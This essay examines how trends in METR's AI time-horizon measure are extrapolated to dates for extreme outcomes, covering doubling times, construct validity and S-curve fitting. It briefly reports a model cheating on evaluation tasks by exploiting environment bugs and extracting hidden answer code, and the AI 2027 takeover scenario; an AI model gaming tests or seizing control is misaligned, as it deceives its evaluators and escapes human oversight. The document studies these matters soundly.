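# Predicting extreme outcomes by extending trends in machine progress: how the argument is built and where it goes wrong

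## How a trend becomes a date

Trend extrapolation is a way to predict a quantity by fitting a curve to its past values and extending the curve to a later date. Demographers use it to forecast populations, and engineers use it to forecast the number of transistors on a chip. Some writers on artificial intelligence use it to predict when an extreme outcome will occur, such as machines taking over all AI research or humanity losing control of them. They choose a measure of what AI systems can do, decide what level they expect would lead to that outcome, and extend the trend to find the year it reaches that level.

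*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by the AI developer Anthropic on how much of its development work AI systems now do, contains a fairly careful example. Anthropic writes that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete has lately doubled about every four months, compared with every seven months before. In March 2024 its model Claude Opus 3 could do software tasks that take people about four minutes. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 could do tasks that take an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 could do tasks that take twelve hours. If the trend holds, tasks that take a skilled person days could come within range during 2026, and tasks that take weeks in 2027.

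### Four premises and a degree of confidence

To get from figures like these to an extreme outcome by a stated year, a writer needs four premises:

- The *measurement premise*: the plotted quantity tracks the ability that matters, and has grown as stated.
- The *curve premise*: the growth follows one particular mathematical form.
- The *continuation premise*: this form will hold until the quantity reaches the threshold, which is the level at which the predicted outcome is supposed to happen.
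- The *outcome premise*: reaching the threshold brings about the extreme outcome.

The writer also claims some degree of confidence, if only by choosing "could" or "will". All four premises together can't be more likely than the least likely one. So someone who fully trusts the measurements but doubts the outcome premise should doubt the conclusion just as much.

Anthropic's statement contains only part of this argument. It asserts the measurement premise, though a footnote defines "reliably" as success half the time. It also asserts a curve that doubles every four months, although that rate is a slightly awkward basis for a single curve because it has already changed once, from seven months to four. The statement supposes, rather than asserts, that the trend will continue ("if this trend holds"), and it says only what "could" happen.

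The outcome premise is missing. Doing software tasks of several weeks is a level on a scale, and nothing in the statement connects that level with an event. Elsewhere in the essay, Anthropic sketches three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls because the apparent exponentials turn out to be S-curves, which start out nearly exponential and then flatten. In the second, which is where Anthropic thinks the evidence points, AI systems do most of the work of AI development while people still choose its direction. In the third, AI systems design their own successors without people, which is known as recursive self-improvement. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because no capability it can measure has yet stopped following the curve, so it leans towards the continuation premise. But it calls recursive self-improvement "not inevitable", and adds that even this would not by itself immediately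 change how industry produces things or how societies organise themselves.

AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025, extends the argument to extreme outcomes. In it, AI systems come close to automating all coding in early 2027, speed up their own improvement and surpass the best humans at every cognitive task within about a year. In one of the two endings, they kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the leading company slows down and its AI turns out to share human goals. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said that he and his co-authors saw 2027 as one of the most likely years for the automation of all human work, and that they wrote two endings partly to avoid seeming more confident than they were.

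### The time horizon

Anthropic's figures come from METR, a non-profit research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's measure, the *time horizon*. This is the length of task that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A system with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

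They wanted such a measure because scores on ordinary benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, approach 100% within a few years and then can't reflect further improvement. A score of 60% on one benchmark also bears no clear relation to 60% on another. Working time has no upper limit, and in principle it puts a system from 2019 and one from 2026 on the same scale.

Kwa and colleagues first assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes. One of the longest, rewriting a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs many times faster, takes around eight hours.

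METR then timed skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, as they did the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, which averages the logarithms of the times so that one very slow attempt counts for less. For 21 tasks without human timings, the researchers estimated the length themselves. Each AI system attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers converted the automatic scores into successes and failures.

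AI systems generally do worse on tasks that take people longer. For each system the researchers fitted a curve to this decline:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, p is the system's probability of success, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The fitting procedure finds the values of h and β that best match the record of successes and failures. When t equals h, the difference of the logarithms is zero, and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The curve has the same shape as an S-curve of growth, but its horizontal axis is task length, not time, so its shape doesn't show whether progress will flatten.

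The measured time horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026), a study of whether firms will start building their own software, notes that the longest horizon in METR's series at 50% success is 17.4 hours, for a model of April 2026. The same model's horizon is 3.1 hours at 80% success.

A twelve-hour time horizon refers to tasks that would take a person twelve hours, though the name can suggest that the system works by itself for that long. One of the measure's main authors, writing for METR (2026), describes it as the amount of serial human labour that a system can replace with a 50% success rate, and adds that AI systems are usually much faster than people when they succeed. METR's tracking page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that because the labour must be serial, solving a thousand separate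 one-hour mathematics problems counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. Anthropic confuses task length with working time when it writes that its model Claude Mythos Preview "could work for" at least 16 hours, since METR's figure is about tasks that would take a person that long.

### A straight line through logarithms

This gives a single horizon for each AI system. To get a trend, Kwa and colleagues plotted the systems' horizons against their announcement dates, from GPT-2 in 2019, with a horizon of two seconds, to o3 in 2025, with 110 minutes. They then fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons.

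The logarithm is there because of how exponential growth behaves. A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same factor in each equal stretch of time, and its doubling time is the time it takes to double. Anthropic's examples, from four minutes to twelve hours, span a factor of 180, or about seven and a half doublings. On an ordinary graph the early values of such a series lie squashed along the bottom and the last few shoot upwards. On a logarithmic scale equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from one minute to two takes up as much room as the step from eight hours to sixteen, and exponential growth becomes a straight line. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, spell out the equivalence. If d is the release date and

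log h = β₀ + β₁ × d

then h = exp(β₀ + β₁ × d), which is an exponential curve. With natural logarithms, the doubling time is 0.693 divided by the slope β₁.

For models from 2019 to early 2025, the slope was one doubling every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues trust this slope more than the horizon of any single model. If the test contains tasks that are easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long, which raises the whole line but changes its slope little.

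In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out that each plotted point is a statistical estimate, and so is open to criticism in a way that a thermometer reading isn't. But METR works out each horizon without using the model's release date, so the method does not force the points into a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian propose better estimates of the horizons but do not challenge the exponential growth.

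### From the line to a date

So far the line only summarises data. Using it to estimate the horizon of a model released between two that METR has tested is *interpolation*. The estimate falls inside the range of the data, and the measured points on either side keep it from being far wrong. *Extrapolation* extends the line beyond that range, where there are no measurements to show that it has the wrong shape.

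Predicting when machines will be able to complete a month-long task means extending the trend both into the future and to tasks longer than any METR has used. The longest task in METR's original set took about 30 hours, and METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

The arithmetic itself is short. If a quantity doubles at a constant interval, the number of doublings between its present level and the threshold is the base-2 logarithm of their ratio. Multiplying by the doubling time gives the wait:

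date = start + doubling time × log₂(threshold / present level)

An example extrapolation can start from Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early February 2026 with a time horizon of about 12 hours. The threshold can be the one Kwa and colleagues use, a month of human work, which they count as 167 hours because people can't work around the clock. They chose a month partly because new employees need about that long to learn enough about a company to be useful, so a system with a month's horizon might be able to pick up the same background. They also state an outcome premise, very cautiously, when they say they "cannot rule out" that such a system would be transformative for society, possibly to the point of being capable of catastrophic harm.

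The ratio of 167 to 12 is 13.9, and its base-2 logarithm is 3.8. The doubling time in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which re-estimated the trend on a larger set of 228 tasks, is 131 days for models released since 2023. Multiplying 3.8 by 131 gives 498 days, and 498 days from early February 2026 is the middle of June 2027. Other thresholds work in the same way:

| Threshold | Working hours | Doublings from 12 hours | Date at 131 days per doubling |
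|---|---|---|---|
| Work-week | 40 | 1.7 | September 2026 |
| Work-month | 167 | 3.8 | June 2027 |
| Work-year | 2,000 | 7.4 | September 2028 |

The date is not very sensitive to the choice of threshold, because the formula takes a logarithm. A work-year is twelve times as long as a work-month, but the trend reaches it only 15 months later. Raising the threshold from one month of work to two delays the date by 131 days. Changing the doubling time has far more effect, because it changes how long every doubling takes.

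The 131-day doubling time dates from January 2026, before METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model in March. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. This makes the trend line flatter, so the corrected doubling time for the January set of models should be a little longer. The difference is probably small, since Malo and colleagues found 129 days when they fitted the data again in October 2026 with later models included.

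Even so, Malo and colleagues put the work-month around September 2027, three months later than the sum above. Nearly all of the gap arises because the sum starts from one model, while they start from the fitted line. Counting back from their date puts the line at 12 hours around May 2026, so Claude Opus 4.6 was about three months ahead of it. Starting from the latest record-holder tends to give an earlier date than starting from the line, because a system that sets a record often lies above the trend.

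The table's date of September 2026 has passed, but nobody can tell from METR's data whether any system had reached a 40-hour horizon by then. METR trusts its tasks only for horizons up to 16 hours, and Malo and colleagues note that the series ends with models released in April.

### Projection and forecast

The June 2027 date is a *projection* of what follows if a trend continues, not a *forecast* of what will happen and how likely it is. Malo and colleagues make this distinction, calling their dates "an extrapolation, not a forecast". Kwa and colleagues similarly extend the full trend since 2019 to a central date of mid-2029 for the work-month, with an 80% interval about two years wide, and call the result a "naive extrapolation" whose error will be smaller than that of a real forecast. The interval reflects noise in the tasks, runs and models. It leaves out any future change in the trend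 and any difference between the test tasks and real work, which they say account for most of their uncertainty.

Anthropic made a forecast in March 2025 when it told the US government, "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", as quoted in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* By "powerful" it meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. This forecast is unconditional, so it will be wrong if early 2027 passes without such systems. Anthropic's 2026 statement is harder to falsify because it is a conditional projection. If progress stalls this winter, its condition will have failed, so the projection will not have been false.

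A projection alone gives no reason to expect an outcome, because it only describes what follows if the trend continues. Turning it into a forecast requires adding a probability that the trend will continue, along with some allowance for the other premises. People often skip this step and drop the condition when they repeat the projection. Kwa and colleagues write in their abstract that AI systems will be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years "if these results generalize to real-world software tasks". Ge and colleagues, in an otherwise careful critique, quote the rest of that sentence as METR's prediction and leave out the "if".

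### Why extrapolate at all

Turning a trend into a date requires many assumptions, but they are easier to inspect than those behind an expert's estimate. An expert who says that AI will do a month's work unaided within two years, or not for thirty, also relies on assumptions about measurement, growth and consequences, and usually nobody else can see them. Someone who disputes a projected date such as June 2027 can change the threshold or the doubling time, or say which premise fails. Ge and colleagues challenged the premise of exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve to METR's public data and argued that a plateau is about equally well supported.

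There is also some evidence that expert intuition has underestimated AI progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, published her forecasts for the year. A month later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she judged those for software engineering "much too conservative". When she made them, the best measured horizon was about five hours, and the 2019 to 2025 trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 covered about half of that distance in February. This is one forecaster in one year, and the trend looked slow as well, but people could use the trend to get a number for February and compare it with the result.

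Malo and colleagues ran a more systematic check. They fitted the line only to leading models released before February 2025, then compared its predictions with the horizons of the eight leading models that METR measured afterwards. The line badly underestimated all eight horizons, typically by a factor of 3.6, or nearly two doublings. They warn that the choice of models and changes in the mix of tasks may account for some of the error.

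## What the plotted quantity measures

A time horizon depends on the tasks METR chose, the people it timed and the curve it fitted, whereas engineers who count the transistors on a chip get the same number whatever method they use. METR can do all the arithmetic correctly and still end up with a poor guide to the ability that matters. Statisticians call this a question of *construct validity*, meaning whether a measure captures what people take it to measure.

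### Points or hours

METR measures AI ability in hours of human work. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, measures it in points on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. In a September 2026 data insight, Epoch estimated that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. That growth is a straight line on an ordinary graph, while METR's time horizons have been doubling every few months.

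Much of the contrast comes from the choice of unit. METR's formula can be rearranged so that each AI system has an ability, a:

log-odds of success = a − β × log₂ t

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and t is again the time the task takes a person. At the 50% horizon, h, success and failure are equally likely, so the log-odds are zero and

h = 2^(a/β)

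Each time the ability a rises by β, the horizon doubles. If ability gains the same number of points every year, the horizon therefore grows exponentially. Ability and horizon both come from the same record of successes and failures, and that record doesn't show that either is the true unit.

Doubling a system's time horizon also raises its success rate on a given task only modestly. In METR's original data, β averages roughly 0.6, so a system that succeeds at a task half the time will succeed about 65% of the time after its horizon doubles, and 77% after it doubles again.

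The choice of unit doesn't change a projected date. A straight line in points and an exponential in hours reach a 167-hour horizon on the same day because they are the same curve in different units. But the unit does affect claims about the size of the change, such as that AI has become ten times better or that progress is explosive. Hours at least mean something outside the test, which Nguyen and Fithian regard as the key idea of METR's plot. Epoch gives up that advantage to combine many benchmarks.

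### Equal multiples, unequal gains

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount, which would make hours an even scale of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and re-estimated the horizons from METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, ending with Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026.

They built two statistical models. One replaces the logarithm of task length with a *spline*, a smooth curve that can be steep in some places and flat in others but never turns downwards. The other combines a spline with item-response theory, which is used in standardised exams to estimate the ability of the examinees and the difficulty of the questions from the same set of answers. In this model, two tasks of equal length can differ in difficulty, and tasks from the same family, such as variants of one problem, tend to be similarly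 difficult. The model also allows for repeated attempts not being independent. When a system tried a task several times, every attempt ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent.

A more flexible model always fits the data used to fit it more closely, so Nguyen and Fithian tested theirs by cross-validation. They split the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each model to four groups, predicted the results in the fifth, and repeated this for every group. They used 12 measures to compare the predictions with those from a version of METR's formula in which all systems share one slope, a version METR had found to predict well. Both new models did better on all 12. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which date from the GPT-4 era. For most individual systems the difference is too small to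 distinguish from chance, and for the strongest systems the three methods give nearly the same results.

The fitted spline is close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. For an AI system, a half-hour task in METR's set is hardly more difficult than a two-minute one, so some of the doublings in horizon required little improvement. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and take up the same height on METR's graph.

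Another of Nguyen and Fithian's results, however, supports the trend. They plotted the abilities from their item-response model without converting them into minutes. After rescaling, these abilities almost exactly reproduce METR's plot, with an R² of 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect match. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that METR may have been estimating general ability on its tasks, and that its numbers are less accurate as measures of task length.

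The exponential growth, which Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute, doesn't depend on the details of METR's formula, at least within the range of the tasks. Beyond that range, the uneven scale matters more. They see no reason to expect the roughly straight relationship between length and difficulty to continue for tasks longer than 30 hours. If difficulty stayed flat between a week and a month, horizons would grow quickly through that range while AI systems improved at their usual pace, and if it rose steeply, horizons would grow slowly. A projection to a month-long horizon assumes that neither happens, and METR has no tasks that could test this.

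### Too few long tasks

Nguyen and Fithian assume, among other things, that the tasks represent real ones and that METR has measured the human times well enough. The second assumption is weakest for the long tasks. Of the 228 tasks, 31 take a person eight hours or more, and only five take 16 hours or more. When METR (2026) expanded the set in January, it had measured human times for only five of those 31, and the lengths of the others are estimates.

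These lengths are noisy. In its March note on modelling choices, METR (2026) calculates that 80% of single human timings lie within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. The tasks labelled longest are probably shorter than their labels, because the most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. That would inflate the horizons of the best systems. As a rough check, METR capped every task length at eight hours, and the horizons of recent models fell by 10 to 15%.

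A few tasks can change a model's measured horizon considerably. About 15% of the tasks are public, and developers might have trained on them, so METR recalculated the horizons without them. Most models' 50% horizons changed little, but that of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from a few machine-learning research tasks on which the model had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop reflects the influence of those few tasks rather than training on them.

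Better performance on short tasks can also lower the estimated horizon. When METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, which it had not actually done, its horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9. The model's occasional failures at easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length.

*How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 LessWrong post by the user shash42, had already pointed out that the leading models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR then had only 14 tasks. METR enlarged the set a month later, but in its February progress report (METR, 2026) it already called the enlarged set nearly saturated.

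In June the problem became acute. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up. By cheating METR means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The horizon depends almost entirely on what one does with such attempts:

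| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

The lowest and highest figures are more than four and a half doublings apart. None of the treatments is obviously right. When a model cheats on a task, the attempt doesn't show whether it could have done the task honestly. Discarding cheating attempts avoids this problem, but it left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

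METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. That is a reasonable way to judge a single model, but because the judgement relies on the trend, it can't count as new evidence that the trend has continued.

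METR's main reply to such worries is that the slope of the trend matters more than any single horizon. METR wrote in January that it had "no idea" whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. But the tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even an error that grew with task length would hardly change the doubling time.

I find no fault with this as a defence of the seven-month doubling time since 2019, but it is a weaker defence of the recent, faster rate. METR adds that one of its researchers, Tom Cunningham, noticed that most of the longer tasks lack human timings, so a systematic error in their estimated lengths could distort the apparent acceleration of 2025. The projections that put a month-long horizon in 2027 rather than 2029 or 2030 rely on that acceleration, and therefore on the tasks whose lengths METR has measured least reliably.

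### Half the time, or four times in five

Much of the 50% in a 50% horizon reflects which tasks of that length a system can do, rather than how reliably it does each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of similar length, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running a system again after it fails therefore often won't help.

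An employer handing work to an AI will usually want better than a 50% chance of success. For Claude Mythos Preview, the 50% horizon is at least 16 hours, while the 80% horizon that Malo and colleagues report is about 3.1 hours. The gap is at least 2.4 doublings, or about ten months at 131 days per doubling. The same model may therefore be described as able to do two-day tasks or a morning's work, depending on the success rate used.

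The true gap between the 50% and 80% horizons could be narrower. METR reads both from the same fitted curve, which has only two adjustable numbers, so the shallow slope that inflates the 50% horizon also depresses the 80% one. In its March note, METR found that reasonable alternative curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

Some work needs much higher reliability. METR mentions tasks that are worth automating only at success rates above 98%, because a mistake has serious consequences or is hard to notice. METR can't measure a 99% horizon, because it would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, with almost none of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no system could score 99%.

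The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and METR expects the same for horizons at higher success rates, though for the highest rates this is still a guess. If METR is right, requiring a higher success rate delays every predicted date by a fixed amount but does not change the doubling time.

### Other kinds of work

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to nine existing benchmarks to test whether other abilities follow the same pattern as software work. Horizons for science questions, competition mathematics and programming ranged from 50 to over 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months, much like those on METR's own tasks. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software grew far more slowly, doubling about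 every 20 months.

METR saw no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. But it could estimate a horizon only where longer tasks are harder for AI, and it excluded benchmarks from the main comparison if this relationship was too weak. On one such benchmark, which tests video understanding, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that slight decline gives a "horizon" of more than 1,000 minutes, which is a poor measure of how well the model understands films. On a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job, which ought to reflect the hours of work involved, did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 would succeed.

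Many of the horizons are also estimated from rough data. For benchmarks that publish only an overall score, METR had to assume that success falls with task length as steeply as it does on its own tasks. None of the benchmarks covers much of the work of managers or nurses, according to METR the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) studied a much wider range of work. They took more than 6,000 tasks that were at least partly text-based from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and gave examples of them to 41 language models. People with experience of the work then judged whether a manager would accept each answer without edits. The models passed this test 60% of the time.

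Mertens and colleagues found that task length made surprisingly little difference to success. Making a task ten times as long lowered a 60% success rate by only 6.6 percentage points, and for about half of the occupational groups they found no reliable relationship between length and success. In log-odds, the slope was −0.27 for each tenfold increase in length. When they analysed METR's data, the slope was −1.08, four times as steep.

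With a slope this flat, the time horizon becomes almost meaningless. It doubles when the log-odds rise by just 0.08, which takes the success rate from 60% to about 62%. Mertens and colleagues therefore get a doubling time of 2.7 months, shorter than METR's, even though the models' success rate on 90-minute tasks took more than a year to rise from 60% to just over 70%. They warn that a nearly flat curve can give a very short doubling time with virtually no additional automation, and they prefer to track the success rate itself.

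The flat slope may partly reflect how Mertens and colleagues ran the study. Every task had to fit into a single self-contained prompt, and they told the models to answer in at most 700 words. This excluded projects that involve many files or repeated discussions with colleagues, which may be the features that make long work hard. They checked some other explanations. Removing the shortest tasks from METR's data barely changed its slope, and errors in their own task lengths would have to be implausibly large, typically a factor of 5.5, to account for the whole difference. They think it more likely that the slopes differ because the kinds of task differ, since METR's are more deterministic.

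A forecaster can therefore defend the time horizon as a measure when predicting the automation of software engineering. But they can't simply apply METR's doubling time to office work in general, because in much of that work there may be no particular task length at which AI systems start to fail.

### Which points go into the line

The trend also depends on which systems and tasks people include. METR cautions readers not to treat its series as a complete record of the most capable models. METR has limited capacity, and its tracking page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a published horizon. The point for Claude Mythos Preview comes from an early version, which Alexander Barry, who wrote METR's March note, describes as notably less capable than the one Anthropic launched in April. A missing or low point at the end of a short series can make progress appear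 to have slowed when it hasn't.

The choice of tasks may bias the measurement in the opposite direction. METR says it mostly builds tasks that current models can't do but that models might manage within one or two years. That keeps the test useful, but it leaves out work that AI systems will still fail at in ten years. METR acknowledges possible selection bias. It also notes that developers can train models on almost any task that a computer can score, so a test made of such tasks tends to favour the abilities that are easiest to improve.

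*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that an economy organised around growth makes advanced AI more dangerous. As part of the case, it projects that AI will be "roughly 5000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030". Its graph shows all 32 models in METR's data up to November 2025, but according to the supplementary information, O'Neill and colleagues selected only the ten with "gpt" in their names to fit the line.

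This filter removes every model from Anthropic and Google. It also removes OpenAI's o3, which had one of the longest horizons of early 2025, because its name doesn't contain "GPT". Four of the remaining ten models are versions of GPT-4 released within about a year of each other. O'Neill and colleagues give no reason for the filter and don't mention it in the main text or the graph's caption.

Here it seems to have had little effect on the doubling time, which the paper gives as approximately seven months. A fit to all 32 models elsewhere in the paper gives 6.8 months, with a 95% interval of 6.0 to 7.8. But small differences in doubling time compound, so from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the end of 2030, that interval allows for growth of anywhere from about 4,000 to about 50,000 times.

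O'Neill and colleagues also selected the trends in a companion graph, which shows 12 AI-related quantities that all grow exponentially. They began with 298 fitted trends, kept the 158 that met certain conditions, including a positive doubling time and a reasonably good fit to an exponential curve, and then picked 12 of these as representative. Quantities that shrank or grew in some other way had little chance of appearing. The graph gives examples of exponential growth, but it can't show how common such growth is in AI.

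The word "capable" is a bigger problem than either filter. The projection shows a 5,000-fold increase in the length of task that a model completes with 80% probability. O'Neill and colleagues call this length "task difficulty", but Nguyen and Fithian found that a task can be many times longer and hardly more difficult. On Nguyen and Fithian's ability scale, the same projection would be a rise of about 12 equal steps, which can't be described as "5000 times more capable" because the scale has no natural zero.

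## Exponential or S-shaped: why early data cannot decide

The June 2027 date for a month-long horizon assumes that time horizons keep growing exponentially. As critics often point out, nothing grows exponentially for ever, so the real curve must be S-shaped. But this doesn't establish when growth will slow, and a forecaster can't find out by fitting an S-curve to the measurements so far, because the early part of an S-curve contains almost no information about its ceiling.

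### How an S-curve hides its ceiling

The best-known S-curve is the logistic curve. It describes a quantity y that grows at a rate k while it is small, and slows down in proportion to how much of its ceiling, L, it has already reached:

growth of y per unit of time = k × y × (1 − y/L)

While y is tiny compared with L, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is exponential. As y approaches L, the bracket shrinks to zero and growth stops. The solution of this equation is

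y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where t is time and t₀ is the date of the inflection point, when y is exactly half of L.

Long before t₀, the exponential term in the denominator is so large that the 1 next to it makes no difference. The curve is then almost identical to the exponential

E = L × e^(k(t − t₀))

To see how soon the two separate, put E into the solution. This gives y = L × E / (L + E), which rearranges to

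(E − y) / E = y / L

The left side is the fraction by which the S-curve has fallen below its early exponential, and the right side is the fraction of the ceiling it has reached. At a tenth of the ceiling, the S-curve is therefore 10% below the exponential. At half the ceiling it is 50% below, or one doubling behind.

A shortfall of 10% would be too small to detect in METR's data. It amounts to about 20 days of progress at a doubling time of 131 days, whereas leaving out METR's public tasks changed the estimated horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%. By the time the shortfall is large enough to notice, the curve is already close to its inflection point. It rises from a tenth of its ceiling to half, where the inflection point lies, in only 3.2 of the original doubling times, or about 14 months at METR's rate.

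The ceiling can still greatly change a projected date. The table below shows the earlier extrapolation from Claude Opus 4.6 to a work-month for different ceilings, with the early doubling time kept at 131 days.

| Ceiling | Shortfall in February 2026 | Date of a 167-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | June 2027 |
| 1,000 hours | 1.2% | July 2027 |
| 334 hours | 3.6% | October 2027 |
| 200 hours | 6% | May 2028 |
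| 150 hours | 8% | Never |

By February 2026 none of these curves has dropped more than 8% below its own early exponential, so METR's measurements can't distinguish between them, even though one of them never reaches a work-month.

In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, a paper on forecasting with S-curves (sigmoids), Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) describe the same problem in general terms. Early data give a good estimate of the growth rate k but hardly constrain the ceiling, while data from after the inflection point give a good estimate of the ceiling but a poor one of the growth rate. In one simulation, they took five measurements from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, the last when the curve had reached 27% of that ceiling, and added random errors of about 0.05. Over 500 repetitions, the average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88, or 1.04 if they supplied the correct growth rate.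 The closeness of these averages to 1 is weak evidence that early data can reveal the ceiling, because the fits allowed only ceilings between 0 and 2, a range centred on the right answer. They also warn that the estimate from any single run is far more uncertain than the average.

The logistic curve is a favourable case for forecasting because it bends slightly from the start. Sandberg and colleagues describe another S-curve that grows exactly exponentially until it reaches half its ceiling, and only then slows. Even infinitely many perfect measurements from below that point would not be enough to determine the ceiling. Some real processes may be like this. The enthusiasts who first buy a new technology often differ from later buyers, so early sales may be of little use for predicting the eventual size of the market.

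A computer will fit an S-curve to early data, but Sandberg and colleagues found that such fits tend to err toward an inflection point close to the present and a ceiling close to twice the current level. They recommend treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound, unless there is reason to expect growth to slow unusually sharply. In *Forecasting s-curves is hard*, the engineer Constance Crozier reports a similar simulation using data generated from a true S-curve plus noise. The fitting procedure found the correct curve only once the data had started to level off.

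### A ceiling of about four hours

In February 2026, Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. Kwa and colleagues had also fitted a sigmoid to earlier data and placed the inflection far in the future.

The two groups disagree partly because they measured error differently. METR fits its line to the logarithms of the horizons, so a twofold error counts the same for a weak model as for a strong one. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizons themselves, measured in minutes, which gives the longest horizons nearly all the weight. If a curve puts GPT-2's horizon at 20 seconds instead of two, ten times too long, the squared error is 0.09. If it overestimates GPT-5's 137-minute horizon by 10%,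 the squared error is about 190, some 2,000 times as much.

The early models therefore had almost no influence on the fitted sigmoid, although they cover most of the period in which growth looked exponential. In effect, Ge and colleagues fitted the curve to the handful of models released since late 2024. The horizons of those models lie close to a straight line on a linear scale. A logistic curve is nearly straight around its inflection point, so the fitting procedure placed them there.

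Weighting the data this way has some merit, because recent points contain most of the information about a coming bend. Sandberg and colleagues mention the forecaster Theodore Modis's suggestion to fit an S-curve several times with different weights and keep the highest ceiling. But the errors in METR's horizons are roughly proportional to the horizons themselves, which is the usual reason for working with logarithms. Ge and colleagues report only one weighting for their sigmoid.

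Ge and colleagues also report a mean squared error of 27 for the sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential, which correspond to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. The comparison is biased towards the sigmoid, because they chose it to minimise this error and METR did not choose its line that way. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they tested every curve on the data they had used to fit it.

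They don't state the ceiling of their curve, but it can be estimated from the date of the inflection, when a logistic curve is at half its ceiling. That date, 6 June 2025, falls between the releases of o3 in April, with a horizon of somewhat under two hours, and GPT-5 in August, with a horizon of 137 minutes. If the curve passes between these two points, it is at about two hours at the inflection, and its ceiling is about four. The curve doesn't have to fit the points exactly, so a range of three to five hours is safer.

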